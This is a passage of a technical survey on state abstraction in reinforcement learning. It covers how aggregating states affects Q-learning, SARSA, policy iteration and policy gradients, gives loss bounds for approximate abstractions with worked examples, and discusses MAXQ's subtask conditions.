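When Q-learning on blocks supplies the weights through the agent's own visits, Singh and colleagues give an explicit formula for the limit. It applies to an agent that follows a fixed policy, tries every action in every state, and visits each state with a stable long-run frequency. Write $d_\pi(s)$ for the share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The table then converges to the solution of

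$$Q(\bar s,a) = \sum_{s \in \bar s} w_\pi(s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'} Q(\phi(s'),a')\Big], \qquad w_\pi(s) = \frac{d_\pi(s)}{\sum_{u \in \bar s} d_\pi(u)}.$$

The result therefore depends on the policy that gathers the data, unlike the result of Q-learning with one entry per ground state.

The formula applies to a policy that has the same action probabilities in every state of a block. If these probabilities differ, the samples of action $a$ come mostly from the states where the policy favours $a$. The weight of state $s$ for action $a$ is then proportional to $d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking $a$ in $s$, so the weights differ between actions, as in Hutter's example.

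A small problem from *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows how much the behaviour policy can matter. From state A, the agent goes left through B and D or right through C and E before the episode ends. Its choice matters only in A. The abstraction merges B with E and C with D. Leaving B or C gives a reward of −1, leaving D gives 1 and leaving E gives 3, so the total reward is 0 for going left and 2 for going right.

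Let $\rho$ be the share of episodes in which the behaviour policy goes right, and let $b$ and $c$ be the learned values of the blocks {B, E} and {C, D}. Without discounting, the equations become

$$b = 3\rho + (1-\rho)(c - 1), \qquad c = \rho\,(b - 1) + (1-\rho).$$

The entry for left in A is $b$, because left leads to B, and the entry for right is $c$. At $\rho = 0.2$ the solution is $b \approx 0.33$ and $c \approx 0.67$, so the agent learns to go right. At $\rho = 0.4$ it is $b \approx 0.95$ and $c \approx 0.58$, so the agent learns to go left. The learned action switches at $\rho = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.29$. Only the way the agent gathers its data has changed. Gathering more data on the better action makes that action look worse, because each trip to the right passes through E, whose high value raises the value of the block that left leads to.

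### Learning that never settles

Most learning agents use their current table to choose actions. In this problem, if the agent mostly goes left, its table soon gives going right the higher value. Once it mostly goes right, going left comes to have the higher value again. In 1996, Geoffrey Gordon reported that SARSA could oscillate in this way, and named the behaviour "chattering". SARSA is a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the value of the action the agent takes next, instead of the highest value in the next state.

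Learning can have outcomes other than oscillation. Young and Sutton keep the same five states and merging, and change only when the rewards arrive along each path. Going left is always worth 0 and going right is always worth 2. Their learner measures the block values under its current policy, using the total reward to the end of the episode, and switches to whichever action leads to the more valuable block.

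| Values of B, D, C and E | {B, E} and {C, D} when the agent goes left | {B, E} and {C, D} when the agent goes right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 and 1, so it switches to right | 3 and 2, so it switches to left | Endless alternation |
| 0, −1, 2, −1 | 0 and −1, so it stays left | −1 and 2, so it stays right | Depends on the starting policy |
| 0, −1, 2, 3 | 0 and −1, so it stays left | 3 and 2, so it switches to left | Always ends on left |

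In every case, the measured values are exactly right for the states the agent is visiting. But the other action leads to a state it has stopped visiting. The agent evaluates that action using the value of the state's block, which comes entirely from the block's other member.

The last row is the most worrying because learning settles and nothing looks wrong. Young and Sutton tested all three versions with Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, which learn an explicit policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic). On the last version, all three methods consistently ended on the inferior policy. Q-learning at first moved towards the better policy, then away from it as its estimates improved.

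Gordon later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, that the estimates stay bounded in a version of SARSA where the agent keeps its policy fixed within each episode. Each policy has its own fixed point, and during an episode the updates pull the estimates towards the fixed point of the current policy. There are finitely many such policies, so their fixed points all lie in a bounded region, and the estimates end up in a bounded region too. Gordon concedes that the bound is too loose to show that the estimates are useful.

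Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, note that shrinking the step size does not solve the problem. The estimates can then converge while the policy keeps switching. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reserves the word "chattering" for this case. The estimates settle on the boundary between two greedy policies, where even a tiny update changes the choice. In the first row of the table, this boundary is where both blocks are worth 1.5. The agent goes right in half of its episodes and earns 1 on average instead of 2. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, analyse such boundaries with differential inclusions, which are differential equations that allow a range of directions at a point. They also find that separate runs of the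 same algorithm can end in different places, possibly including the worst policy.

Another approach is to make the policy change gradually with the estimates. A softmax policy does this by making actions with higher estimates more likely, and a "temperature" sets how strongly it favors the action with the highest estimate. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* proves that SARSA converges if the policy responds smoothly enough to the estimates. But Zhang and colleagues observe that, for such proofs to apply, the temperature may have to be so high that the policy is close to random.

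Convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy, either. In the first row of the table, a softmax policy at any temperature agrees with the block values only when it chooses left and right with equal probability. Both actor-critic methods settled on a mixed policy of this kind. In the last row, the block that left leads to always looks better by 1, so smoothing weakens the preference for the wrong action but doesn't remove it.

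### Using the complete return

Bootstrapping uses the current estimate for the next block in place of the rewards still to come. This causes the error in Jong and Stone's example, because the estimate for the X = 1 block is the same whichever state in it the agent has reached. A learner can instead wait until the episode ends and record the total reward it collected after each action. Its samples for solid in the X = 0 block are then all 3, and its samples for dashed are never more than 2, so it chooses solid.

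Intermediate methods such as SARSA($\lambda$) blend the two kinds of target, giving weight $\lambda$ to the actual return and $1-\lambda$ to the estimate, so $\lambda = 0$ is ordinary SARSA and $\lambda = 1$ uses the complete return. Suppose the agent takes dashed in the X = 1 block, and its current estimate for that action is $v$. The target for solid in the X = 0 block is then $(1-\lambda)v + 3\lambda$, and the target for dashed is $1 + (1-\lambda)v + \lambda$. Solid has the higher target only when $\lambda > 1/2$. Loch's *The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies* cites experiments in which SARSA($\lambda$) efficiently found such policies for agents with limited sensors. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, much as a lifted policy uses only the current block.

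The drawback of learning from complete returns is their higher variance. Suppose that 100 more steps follow the agent's choice, and that each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The complete return then has a standard deviation of 10. If the values of two actions differ by 1, the agent needs about 1,800 episodes of each action for that difference to equal three standard errors. With a one-step target whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, it would need 18 of each. Young and Sutton give lower variance as the most obvious reason to prefer value-based methods, and add that these methods can learn from single transitions.

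Where the learner stores the return also matters. Young and Sutton's learner uses complete returns and still fails, because it stores them as values of blocks and then chooses an action by looking one step ahead. In Jong and Stone's example, that method would again choose dashed. Storing the return with the action taken in A would solve all three of Young and Sutton's versions, since A has a block to itself and the learner would see returns of 0 and 2.

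That fix stops working once the states where the agent has to choose are merged. Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, describes a chain of blocks in which the agent can either move one block towards a cost-free resting place, at no cost, or stay where it is, at a cost that grows with its distance from the resting place. Each block also contains a second copy of its state, in which the reward for staying is 1 higher. From every ordinary state, the best plan is to keep moving, and a policy on blocks can express it.

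Russo applies approximate policy iteration. Each iteration computes the exact action values of the current policy, averages them equally over the two copies, and switches every block to the action with the higher average. Suppose the current policy moves out of a block and then stays in the next one forever. Staying in the first block for one extra step before moving has a true value 1/2 lower than moving immediately. Averaging over the copies adds 1/2 to the value of staying, which creates a tie, and the example breaks ties in favour of staying. Making the true difference slightly smaller removes the need for a tie-break. A block where the current policy stays forever switches to moving. The blocks therefore keep alternating between moving and staying, and the agent never moves more than once before it stops and incurs the penalty.

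With 100 blocks and a discount factor of 0.99, stopping near the far end loses about 31 per step, even though the action values of two merged states never differ by more than 1. In Russo's simulation, the algorithm reached an optimal policy on its second iteration, then got worse and ended up cycling between two bad policies.

### Searching over policies

An agent can also skip the value estimates and compare whole policies. Jong and Stone's example has only four deterministic policies on blocks. The two that begin with solid collect 3, dashed followed by dashed collects 2, and dashed followed by solid collects 1. Running each policy once is enough to find the best.

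Larger problems have too many policies to try each one, so policy gradient methods give each action a probability and adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises the expected reward. Young and Sutton note that, when this direction is computed from complete returns, the best policy that the abstraction can express is always a point where the method can stop. In their last version, Q-learning moves away from that policy.

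On Russo's chain, a policy gradient method converged smoothly to the optimal policy. Russo explains the difference by proving that one policy gradient method is identical to approximate policy iteration with two changes. It weights the states in a block by how often the current policy visits them, and it shifts the policy a little at a time instead of switching it outright. Weighting by visits is not enough on its own, because the visits can change completely when the policy switches. Russo gives a second chain on which approximate policy iteration with only that change also cycles.

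Young and Sutton's actor-critic methods take small steps and still fail, so small steps alone are not enough. Their critic stores one value per block of next states, whereas Russo's stores one value per block and action. The effect of a small policy change depends only on the visit-weighted average of the action values in each block. Russo's critic estimates exactly this average, so merging states adds no error to the direction of the step.

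Policy search has its own ways to fail. It inherits the variance of complete returns, and it can get stuck. Change two rewards in Jong and Stone's example, so that solid pays 0 in the rich state and 1 in the poor state. Dashed is still optimal in both, and solid followed by dashed still collects 3. If the agent takes solid with probability $p$ when X = 0 and dashed with probability $q$ when X = 1, its expected reward is

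$$J(p,q) = 3pq + 2(1-p).$$

Raising $p$ helps only if $q$ is above 2/3, and raising $q$ has little effect while $p$ is small. A search that starts at $p = q = 0.1$ drives $p$ to 0 and stops with a reward of 2. Starting some episodes in the rich state would prevent this, because $q$ would then keep rising until solid became the better first action. Russo's guarantee for policy gradient methods requires a positive probability of starting in each block, and Russo calls a varied starting distribution critical to the methods' practical success. Meeting that condition may not be enough here, because if episodes that start in the X = 1 block always start in the poor state, they do not lead the search to raise $q$.

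The search also needs the right objective. In Hutter's example, an agent that always takes $\beta$ earns 1/4 per step in the long run, and one that always takes $\alpha$ earns 1/6. A search that ranks policies by long-run average reward therefore picks $\beta$. That is correct if the goal is the long-run average, but at a discount factor of 0 only the immediate reward counts, and $\alpha$ gives a higher one in both states. To find $\alpha$, the search has to score both policies by immediate reward from the same distribution of starting states.

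## How much is lost when the conditions hold only approximately

Outside small examples, two states rarely have exactly equal optimal action values. Suppose instead that $Q^*$ varies by at most $\varepsilon$ within each block, so that $|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon$ for every action and any two states in the same block. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is $Q^*$-irrelevance, and the lifted policy $\pi$ is optimal. For larger $\varepsilon$, its loss in any state, under any weighting, is at most

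$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Hutter proved this for processes that can depend on the whole history. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman gave a different proof for MDPs in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2016).

### Why $1-\gamma$ appears twice

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from planning with slightly wrong values. As in the proof for bisimulation, let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the abstract and ground action values. If the abstract MDP had the right value for every next state, $\bar Q^*(\phi(s),a)$ would be the average of $Q^*$ over the block, which is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*(s,a)$. But its values for the next states can be off by up to $\delta$, which adds at most $\gamma\delta$ to the error after discounting. So $\delta \le \varepsilon + \gamma\delta$, which gives $\delta \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

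The other factor comes from acting on those values at every step. Let $\bar a$ be the action that looks best in the abstract MDP and $a^*$ the action that is best in $s$. Then

$$Q^*(s,\bar a) \;\ge\; \bar Q^*(\phi(s),\bar a) - \delta \;\ge\; \bar Q^*(\phi(s),a^*) - \delta \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a^*) - 2\delta.$$

Taking $\bar a$ once and acting optimally afterwards loses at most $2\delta$ in value. The lifted policy can lose this much at every step, so its total loss is at most $2\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = 2\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

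Abel and colleagues derive the first factor by considering a process that follows the abstract MDP for $T$ steps and the ground MDP after that. Each additional abstract step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ times a higher power of $\gamma$, so the total error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is empty once it reaches that number.

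| $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Bound at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Bound is empty from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | $\varepsilon = 0.025$ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | $\varepsilon = 0.005$ |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of the largest possible value requires $\varepsilon = 0.00005$.

### An example that comes close to the bound

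The loss does depend on $\gamma$. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) gives an example, which we fill in with numbers for $\gamma = 0.9$. In state 1, the agent receives reward 0 and stays there forever. In state 2, it can move to state 1 with reward 0 or stay put with reward $-0.17$. There are many other odd-numbered states, each of which gives reward $-0.01$ and sends the agent to state 1. There are equally many other even-numbered states, each of which gives reward $0.01$ and sends the agent to state 2. The abstraction has one block for odd states and one for even states.

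The optimal value is 0 in states 1 and 2, −0.01 in the other odd states and 0.01 in the other even states, so $V^*$ varies by only 0.01 within each block. With equal weights, nearly all the weight in each block falls on states other than 1 and 2. The odd block then seems to give a reward of −0.01 per step and lead back to itself, so its value is −0.1. The even block likewise gets a value of 0.1. In state 2, moving to state 1 seems to be worth $0.9 \times (-0.1) = -0.09$, and staying seems to be worth $-0.17 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = -0.08$. The agent therefore stays and receives −0.17 on every step, for a discounted total of −1.7, when it could have received 0.

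In each ground state, Van Roy's agent looks one step ahead with the ground model and uses the block values for the states it might reach, rather than following a lifted policy. Its loss is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest variation of $V^*$ within a block. In this example the bound is 1.8. The agent wrongly accepts any cost below 0.18 if there are enough other states, so the loss can come arbitrarily close to 1.8. Van Roy proves that, with equal weights, the bound is sharp for every $\gamma$.

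A small change to the example gives a similar loss for a lifted policy. Suppose the agent makes the choice in a separate state with its own block, from which it can move to state 1 without penalty or to state 2 with a penalty of 0.17, and suppose state 2 leads back to the choice. Now $Q^*$ also varies by at most 0.01 within each block. Moving to state 2 is still optimal in the abstract MDP, so the lifted policy incurs the penalty on every second step. The discounted total is 0.89, compared with a bound of 2.

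### Weighting states by where the policy goes

When the conditions hold exactly, the weighting makes no difference, but once the values in a block differ, the abstract values depend on the weights. The bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ holds for all weightings, though the loss can be far smaller under some of them.

Van Roy shows that one weighting removes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. It weights each state by how often the resulting policy visits it. If $\mu(s)$ is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in $s$, then

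$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\big[V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)\big] \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.09 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.99 for $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 1.8 and 198 for equal weights.

The proof uses the fact that replacing each state's value with its block's average does not change the average over the policy's own visits, provided that the weights match those visits. The block values, averaged over the visits, therefore equal the policy's true average value. Some block values may be too high and others too low, but these errors cancel on average. The remaining error is the distance between the block values and $V^*$, which contributes only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

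If small random jumps keep both blocks in use in the example, almost all visits to the odd block are to state 1 and almost all those to the even block are to state 2. The block values are then close to 0, which is correct for states 1 and 2, and the agent moves to state 1.

The left side of this bound is an average, so a state that the policy rarely visits can still have a large loss. The difference between that state's loss and the average shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1 if the agent can get from any state to any other, because the starting state then has less effect on the average reward per step.

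Finding these weights is a bigger problem. They depend on the policy, which depends on the block values, which depend on the weights, and sometimes no policy is consistent with its own weights. Van Roy ensures that a consistent policy exists by making the agent explore a little, which adds a small term to the bound. Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes SARSA, produces this weighting automatically. If it converges, its limit satisfies the bound. But Van Roy knows of no algorithm guaranteed to converge here, and the chattering in Young and Sutton's examples is one way temporal-difference learning can fail to converge. Russo obtains a similar improvement for policy gradient methods. Their loss per step is at most the largest difference between action values in a block, while approximate policy iteration can lose $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much.

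### Other ways to measure similarity

Abel and colleagues also prove bounds for three other measures of similarity. One compares rewards and transitions, as bisimulation does, but allows each reward and each block-to-block probability to differ by up to $\varepsilon$. The other two convert each state's action values into probabilities and compare the probabilities. A Boltzmann distribution gives action $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, and a multinomial distribution gives it one proportional to $Q^*(s,a)$. Both measures can group states whose probabilities are similar but whose action values differ in size. To limit that difference, both bounds assume that the sums used to normalize the probabilities differ by at most $k\varepsilon$ for some constant $k$.

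In the table, $N$ is the number of ground states and $m$ is the number of actions. The last column uses $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $N = 100$, $m = 4$ and $k = 1$, so the largest possible value is 10.

| What may differ by $\varepsilon$ | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 2 |
| Rewards and block-to-block probabilities | $2\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma(N-1))/(1-\gamma)^3$ | 1,802 |
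| Boltzmann probabilities | $2\varepsilon\,(m/(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon k+k)/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 82 |
| Multinomial probabilities | $2\varepsilon\,(m/(1-\gamma)+k)/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 82 |

Each of the last three bounds comes from working out how far $Q^*$ can vary within a block and applying the first bound to the result. The Boltzmann row is less secure than the others because its proof replaces $e^x$ with $1+x$, which is accurate only for small $x$. Action values here can reach 10, where $e^x$ is about 22,000 and $1+x$ is 11.

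The bound for rewards and transitions is so large partly because it grows with the number of ground states. Comparing the abstract and ground MDPs directly gives a smaller one. If there are $K$ blocks and each transition probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then at most $K\varepsilon/2$ of the probability goes to the wrong block, and a wrong block can change the future value by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Repeating the derivation above with this extra error gives a loss of at most

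$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma K \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

With the 100 states in 10 blocks, this is 92 instead of 1,802, but 92 is still more than the largest possible value. The third factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ remains because a small error in a transition probability can affect where the agent is at every later step.

### Distances between states

Allowing every reward and probability to differ by the same $\varepsilon$ ignores where the probability goes. Sending the agent to a nearly identical state should matter less than sending it to a very different one. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup built this idea into bisimulation metrics, which replace the yes-or-no test of bisimulation with a distance:

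$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big( |R(s_1,a) - R(s_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, T(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big) \Big).$$

Here $W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability can be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The definition of $d$ refers to itself, as the Bellman equation does, and repeated substitution solves it. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when some bisimulation groups them together.

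The optimal action values of two states never differ by more than their distance. Applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, starting from zero, converges to $Q^*$. If the current values of any two states differ by at most their distance, the next round's values differ by at most the reward gap plus $\gamma W_d$, which is again at most the distance. So if no two states in a block are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, $Q^*$ varies by at most $\varepsilon$ in the block, and the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Checking this condition requires only the rewards and transitions, not $Q^*$, but it takes a lot of computation because each round has to solve a rearrangement problem for every pair of states and every action. A later section covers neural networks that learn approximate versions of such distances.

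In the robot's room, the distance between two states can be much larger than the difference between their optimal values. With the carpet, the optimal values of far-red and far-blue differ by 0.24, but the distance between them is 1.08. With the alarm button, which gives 1 less reward in a blue room, the distance satisfies $d = 1 + 0.9d$, so $d = 10$. The bound on the loss is then 2,000, although merging the two states loses nothing. These distances are large because the metric, like bisimulation, compares every action.

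### Matching up actions

MDP homomorphisms, which group state-action pairs, have a similar bound. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if $Q^*$ varies by at most $\varepsilon$ among the state-action pairs in each group, the loss is at most

$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

As in the case without actions, the weighting can be anything, and the grouped process need not be Markov. The constant may be larger than necessary. If every abstract action has a counterpart in every state of its block, the derivation for $Q^*$ above applies unchanged and gives $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

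Majeed and Hutter illustrate the result with a grid world that is nearly symmetric about its diagonal, with the target in the top right corner. Going up on one side of the diagonal corresponds to going right on the other, so grouping mirror-image pairs removes about half the states. They alter a single cell, where going up leads to a neighbour with value 3.74 and going down leads to one with value 3.01. They swap the effects of the two actions, add $0.73\gamma$ to the reward for "up" and subtract $0.73\gamma$ from the reward for "down". The cell's transitions no longer match those of its mirror image, so a method that compares transitions would have to separate the two. But $Q^*$ is unchanged, because the new rewards exactly offset the swap, and the smaller grid still works equally well.

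Jonathan Taylor, Precup and Panangaden also define a bisimulation metric of this kind, which matches each action in one state with the closest action in the other, and vice versa. This helps with mirror images but not with the alarm button, because the closest match for pressing it in a red room is still pressing it in a blue one.

### When states share a best action and roughly its value

The bound for $Q^*$ requires every action to have similar values across a block. In the exact case $a^*$-irrelevance is enough, so a natural hope is that it is enough approximately. Suppose that all the states in a block share an optimal action and that $V^*$ varies by at most $\varepsilon$ within the block. Hutter proves that the abstract value of each block is then within

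$$\frac{3\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of $V^*$ for each of its states. The shared optimal actions have nearly the right value in the abstract MDP, with an error of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. But other actions can look better by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and an abstract policy can collect that imaginary gain on every step. The abstract MDP can therefore overvalue a block much more than it can undervalue it.

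This theorem is about the values in the abstract MDP and does not bound the loss of the lifted policy. In 2014 Hutter listed whether such a bound exists as an open problem. A positive answer would have allowed much coarser groupings. For any process, however large, a grid over the values of $Q^*$ gives a finite abstraction with a guaranteed bound on the loss, but the number of blocks grows exponentially with the number of actions. A grid over $V^*$ with a label for the best action would need a number of blocks that grows only linearly.

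According to Majeed, the journal version of Hutter's *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016) proves that the loss can be arbitrarily large for any $\gamma$. An example with $\gamma = 0.9$ shows how this can happen. A block contains a common state with weight 0.999 and a rare state with weight 0.001. In both, a safe action gives a reward of 0.001 and leads to state U, and a risky action leads to state V. In the rare state, the risky action also gives a reward of −7. U and V each give a reward of 1 and end the episode. The safe action is best in both the common and the rare state, and both have value 0.901. But U shares a block with a state whose reward is 0.99, and V shares one with a state whose reward is 1.01.

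With equal weights, the halls' blocks are worth 0.995 and 1.005. The safe action then appears to be worth $0.001 + 0.9 \times 0.995 = 0.8965$ and the risky one $0.9 \times 1.005 - 0.001 \times 7 = 0.8975$. The lifted policy therefore takes the risky action everywhere and loses 7 in the rare state, even though the optimal values vary by at most 0.01 within any block. If the rare state had a tenth of the weight, the penalty could be 70 and the policy would still take the risky action. Even if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an agent can lose nearly all the value of a rare state, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

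The average loss in this example, using the block's weights, is only about $0.001 \times 7 = 0.007$. Majeed therefore tested whether the average loss always stays small, using randomly generated MDPs with 64 states and 2 actions. If it did, large losses should occur mainly in rarely visited states, but the correlation between a state's loss and its rarity never exceeded 0.009 in absolute value. A second test weighted each state's loss by how often the lifted policy visits it, and showed no sign of a bound on the average, even when the merged states had exactly equal $V^*$. This result is hard to reconcile with Hutter's theorem, which rules out any loss if the states also share an optimal action. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about average loss, but the proof that individual states can lose an arbitrary amount does not depend on them.

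The risky action causes trouble because it is almost as good as the safe one in the common state and disastrous in the rare one. Requiring merged states to have the same near-optimal actions would separate the two. Majeed ran the same experiments with a condition of this kind and found no counterexample. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) then proved a loss bound of $(1+3\gamma)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for a condition stricter than Hutter's. This stricter condition needs far fewer blocks than a grid over $Q^*$. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 10% of the largest possible value, the grid may need up to 16 trillion blocks, while the stricter condition needs about 64,000 times a constant that does not depend on the problem. Building either grouping requires the optimal values.

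### A large bound is not a large loss

In the carpeted room, $Q^*$ varies by 0.24 within the far block. The bound on the loss is 47, although no policy in that room can earn more than 1 and the actual loss is 0.

The gap arises because the bound covers the worst case, in which the abstract MDP undervalues the best action by the full $\delta$ and overvalues another by the full $\delta$ in every state the agent reaches. Often the errors for different actions are similar and cancel when the actions are compared. In the carpeted room, the values of stepping forward and waiting both depend on the value of the far block. If that value is wrong, both actions are overvalued or undervalued together, and stepping forward still has the higher value.

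The bound also does not depend on how much better the best action is than the others. By the inequalities above, the lifted policy never chooses an action that is worse than the best one by more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the best action in every state is better than all others by more than this amount, the loss is exactly 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the amount is 0.2. This condition is not necessary, since the loss is also 0 in the carpeted room, which does not meet it.

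Abel and colleagues measured actual losses at $\gamma = 0.95$ in five small problems. They solved each MDP first, merged states whose $Q^*$ values were within $\varepsilon$, and weighted the states in each block equally. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers passengers, merging with $\varepsilon$ between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without losing any value. The bound on the loss there is 16 to 20, and the largest possible value is 20. Merging more states also preserved optimal behaviour in a ten-state chain, and lost very little value in a grid with mines.

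How the loss grew with $\varepsilon$ depended on the problem. In an MDP with 100 states and random transitions, no two states had identical $Q^*$ values, so there was no compression at $\varepsilon = 0$. As $\varepsilon$ increased, the number of blocks and the value of the policy both fell smoothly. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the problem's many near-optimal policies, some of which remain available after each round of merging. In Taxi, both fell abruptly soon after $\varepsilon$ passed 0.02. Once merging hides information the agent needs to deliver its passengers, the agent never reaches the goal and collects no reward.

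## Abstractions supplied in advance and the errors they bring

Abel and colleagues could measure the loss from merging states because they had already solved each problem. When a problem is too large to solve, the abstraction can't be built from its solution. Instead, a programmer may decide which variables matter, an agent may keep only the variables that mattered in earlier tasks, or an engineer may build a simulator that leaves out much of the real system. Each of these gives an abstract MDP whose optimal policy can be poor in the ground MDP, and solving the abstract MDP more carefully will not reveal this.

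### A programmer's subtasks

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a method in which a programmer divides a problem into subtasks that call one another like subroutines, and the agent learns a policy for each subtask. The running example is Taxi, which takes place on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger and put them down. Every action gives a reward of −1, a delivery gives +20, and an illegal pickup or putdown gives an additional −10. There is no discounting. The top task, Root, calls Get to fetch the passenger and Put to deliver them. Both of these call Navigate($t$), which drives the taxi to square $t$.

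MAXQ splits the value of calling subtask $j$ from task $i$ into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,j) = V(j,s) + C(i,s,j).$$

In MAXQ, $V$ is the reward that the agent collects while subtask $j$ runs, and the completion value $C$ is the reward it collects between the end of $j$ and the end of the parent task $i$. Because $V$ and $C$ are stored in separate tables, each table can omit different variables. While the taxi is fetching the passenger, the destination has no effect on the best move, but it does affect the reward still to come, so a single table of $Q^*$ has to include it. MAXQ stores the reward from the delivery in Root's completion table, so the tables for Get can omit the destination.

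Dietterich gives five conditions under which a table can safely drop variables or states:

1. Subtask irrelevance: a subtask may ignore variables that affect neither the rewards of the actions it calls nor how its other variables change. This must hold for every policy of the subtasks below it that also ignores those variables. Navigate needs only the taxi's location and the target, which cuts its completion tables from 8,000 values to 400.
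2. Leaf irrelevance: the reward table of a basic action may ignore variables that don't change the expected immediate reward. A move always costs 1, so each move needs one value instead of 500.
3. Result distribution irrelevance: a completion table may ignore variables that don't affect where the called subtask ends. Get always ends at the passenger's starting square, so Root's completion table for Get needs only 16 values, for four starting squares and four destinations.
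4. Termination: if the end of a subtask also ends the task that called it, the completion value is 0 and needs no table. Put ends Root in this way.
5. Shielding: a subtask needs no values for states in which it can never run.

Subtask irrelevance is close to bisimulation within a single subtask. Result distribution irrelevance rarely holds when rewards are discounted, because the value of later rewards depends on how many steps the subtask takes, which depends on where the taxi started.

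Without state abstraction, MAXQ stores 14,000 values for Taxi, while ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000. With it, MAXQ stores 632, of which 400 are for Navigate and 200 are for picking up and putting down. Dietterich tested both versions of MAXQ on a noisy variant of Taxi in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, averaging 100 runs. Without the abstractions, MAXQ learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, but with them it learned much faster.

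Under these conditions, learning converges to a recursively optimal policy, provided that the agent also ignores the dropped variables when it explores. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask does the best it can given the policies of the subtasks it calls, but the whole policy can still be far from optimal. Suppose an agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible, and one subtask is to leave a room by either of two doors. The left door is 3 steps away, with the goal 9 steps beyond it. The right door is 5 steps away, with the goal 2 steps beyond it. The subtask learns to use the left door because it is closer, so the whole trip takes 12 steps instead of 7. Dietterich notes that the programmer can avoid this by giving the subtask extra rewards that rank its possible endings, but the programmer must then guess how good each ending is.

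A variable that seems irrelevant to a subtask can also affect its rewards. Dietterich adds a fuel tank to Taxi. Each move uses one unit of fuel, the taxi can refill at a station, and running out ends the episode with a penalty of 20. Although fuel shouldn't affect the route to a given square, it fails the subtask irrelevance condition for Navigate because the penalty arrives during a move, which makes the reward for moving depend on the fuel level.

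Suppose a designer drops the fuel variable from the Put subtask and every subtask below it. A delivery eight squares away is worth 11 if there is enough fuel, but one trip in ten starts with fuel for only three squares and is worth −23. The agent learns a value of 7.6 for delivering, whatever the fuel level. A detour to the filling station lowers the return by 5 and seems to gain nothing, because delivering has the same learned value with a full tank. The taxi never refuels, and on low-fuel trips it gets −23 instead of the 6 it would get by refueling first. More experience doesn't help, since 7.6 is the correct average for this policy.

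Dietterich restores the conditions by splitting the reward by hand and assigning the fuel penalty to Root, which tracks the fuel level. Unlike $Q^*$-irrelevance, these conditions involve only one-step rewards, transitions and the rules for ending subtasks, so an agent that has learned a one-step model can check them without solving the problem.

### Variables that earlier tasks did not need

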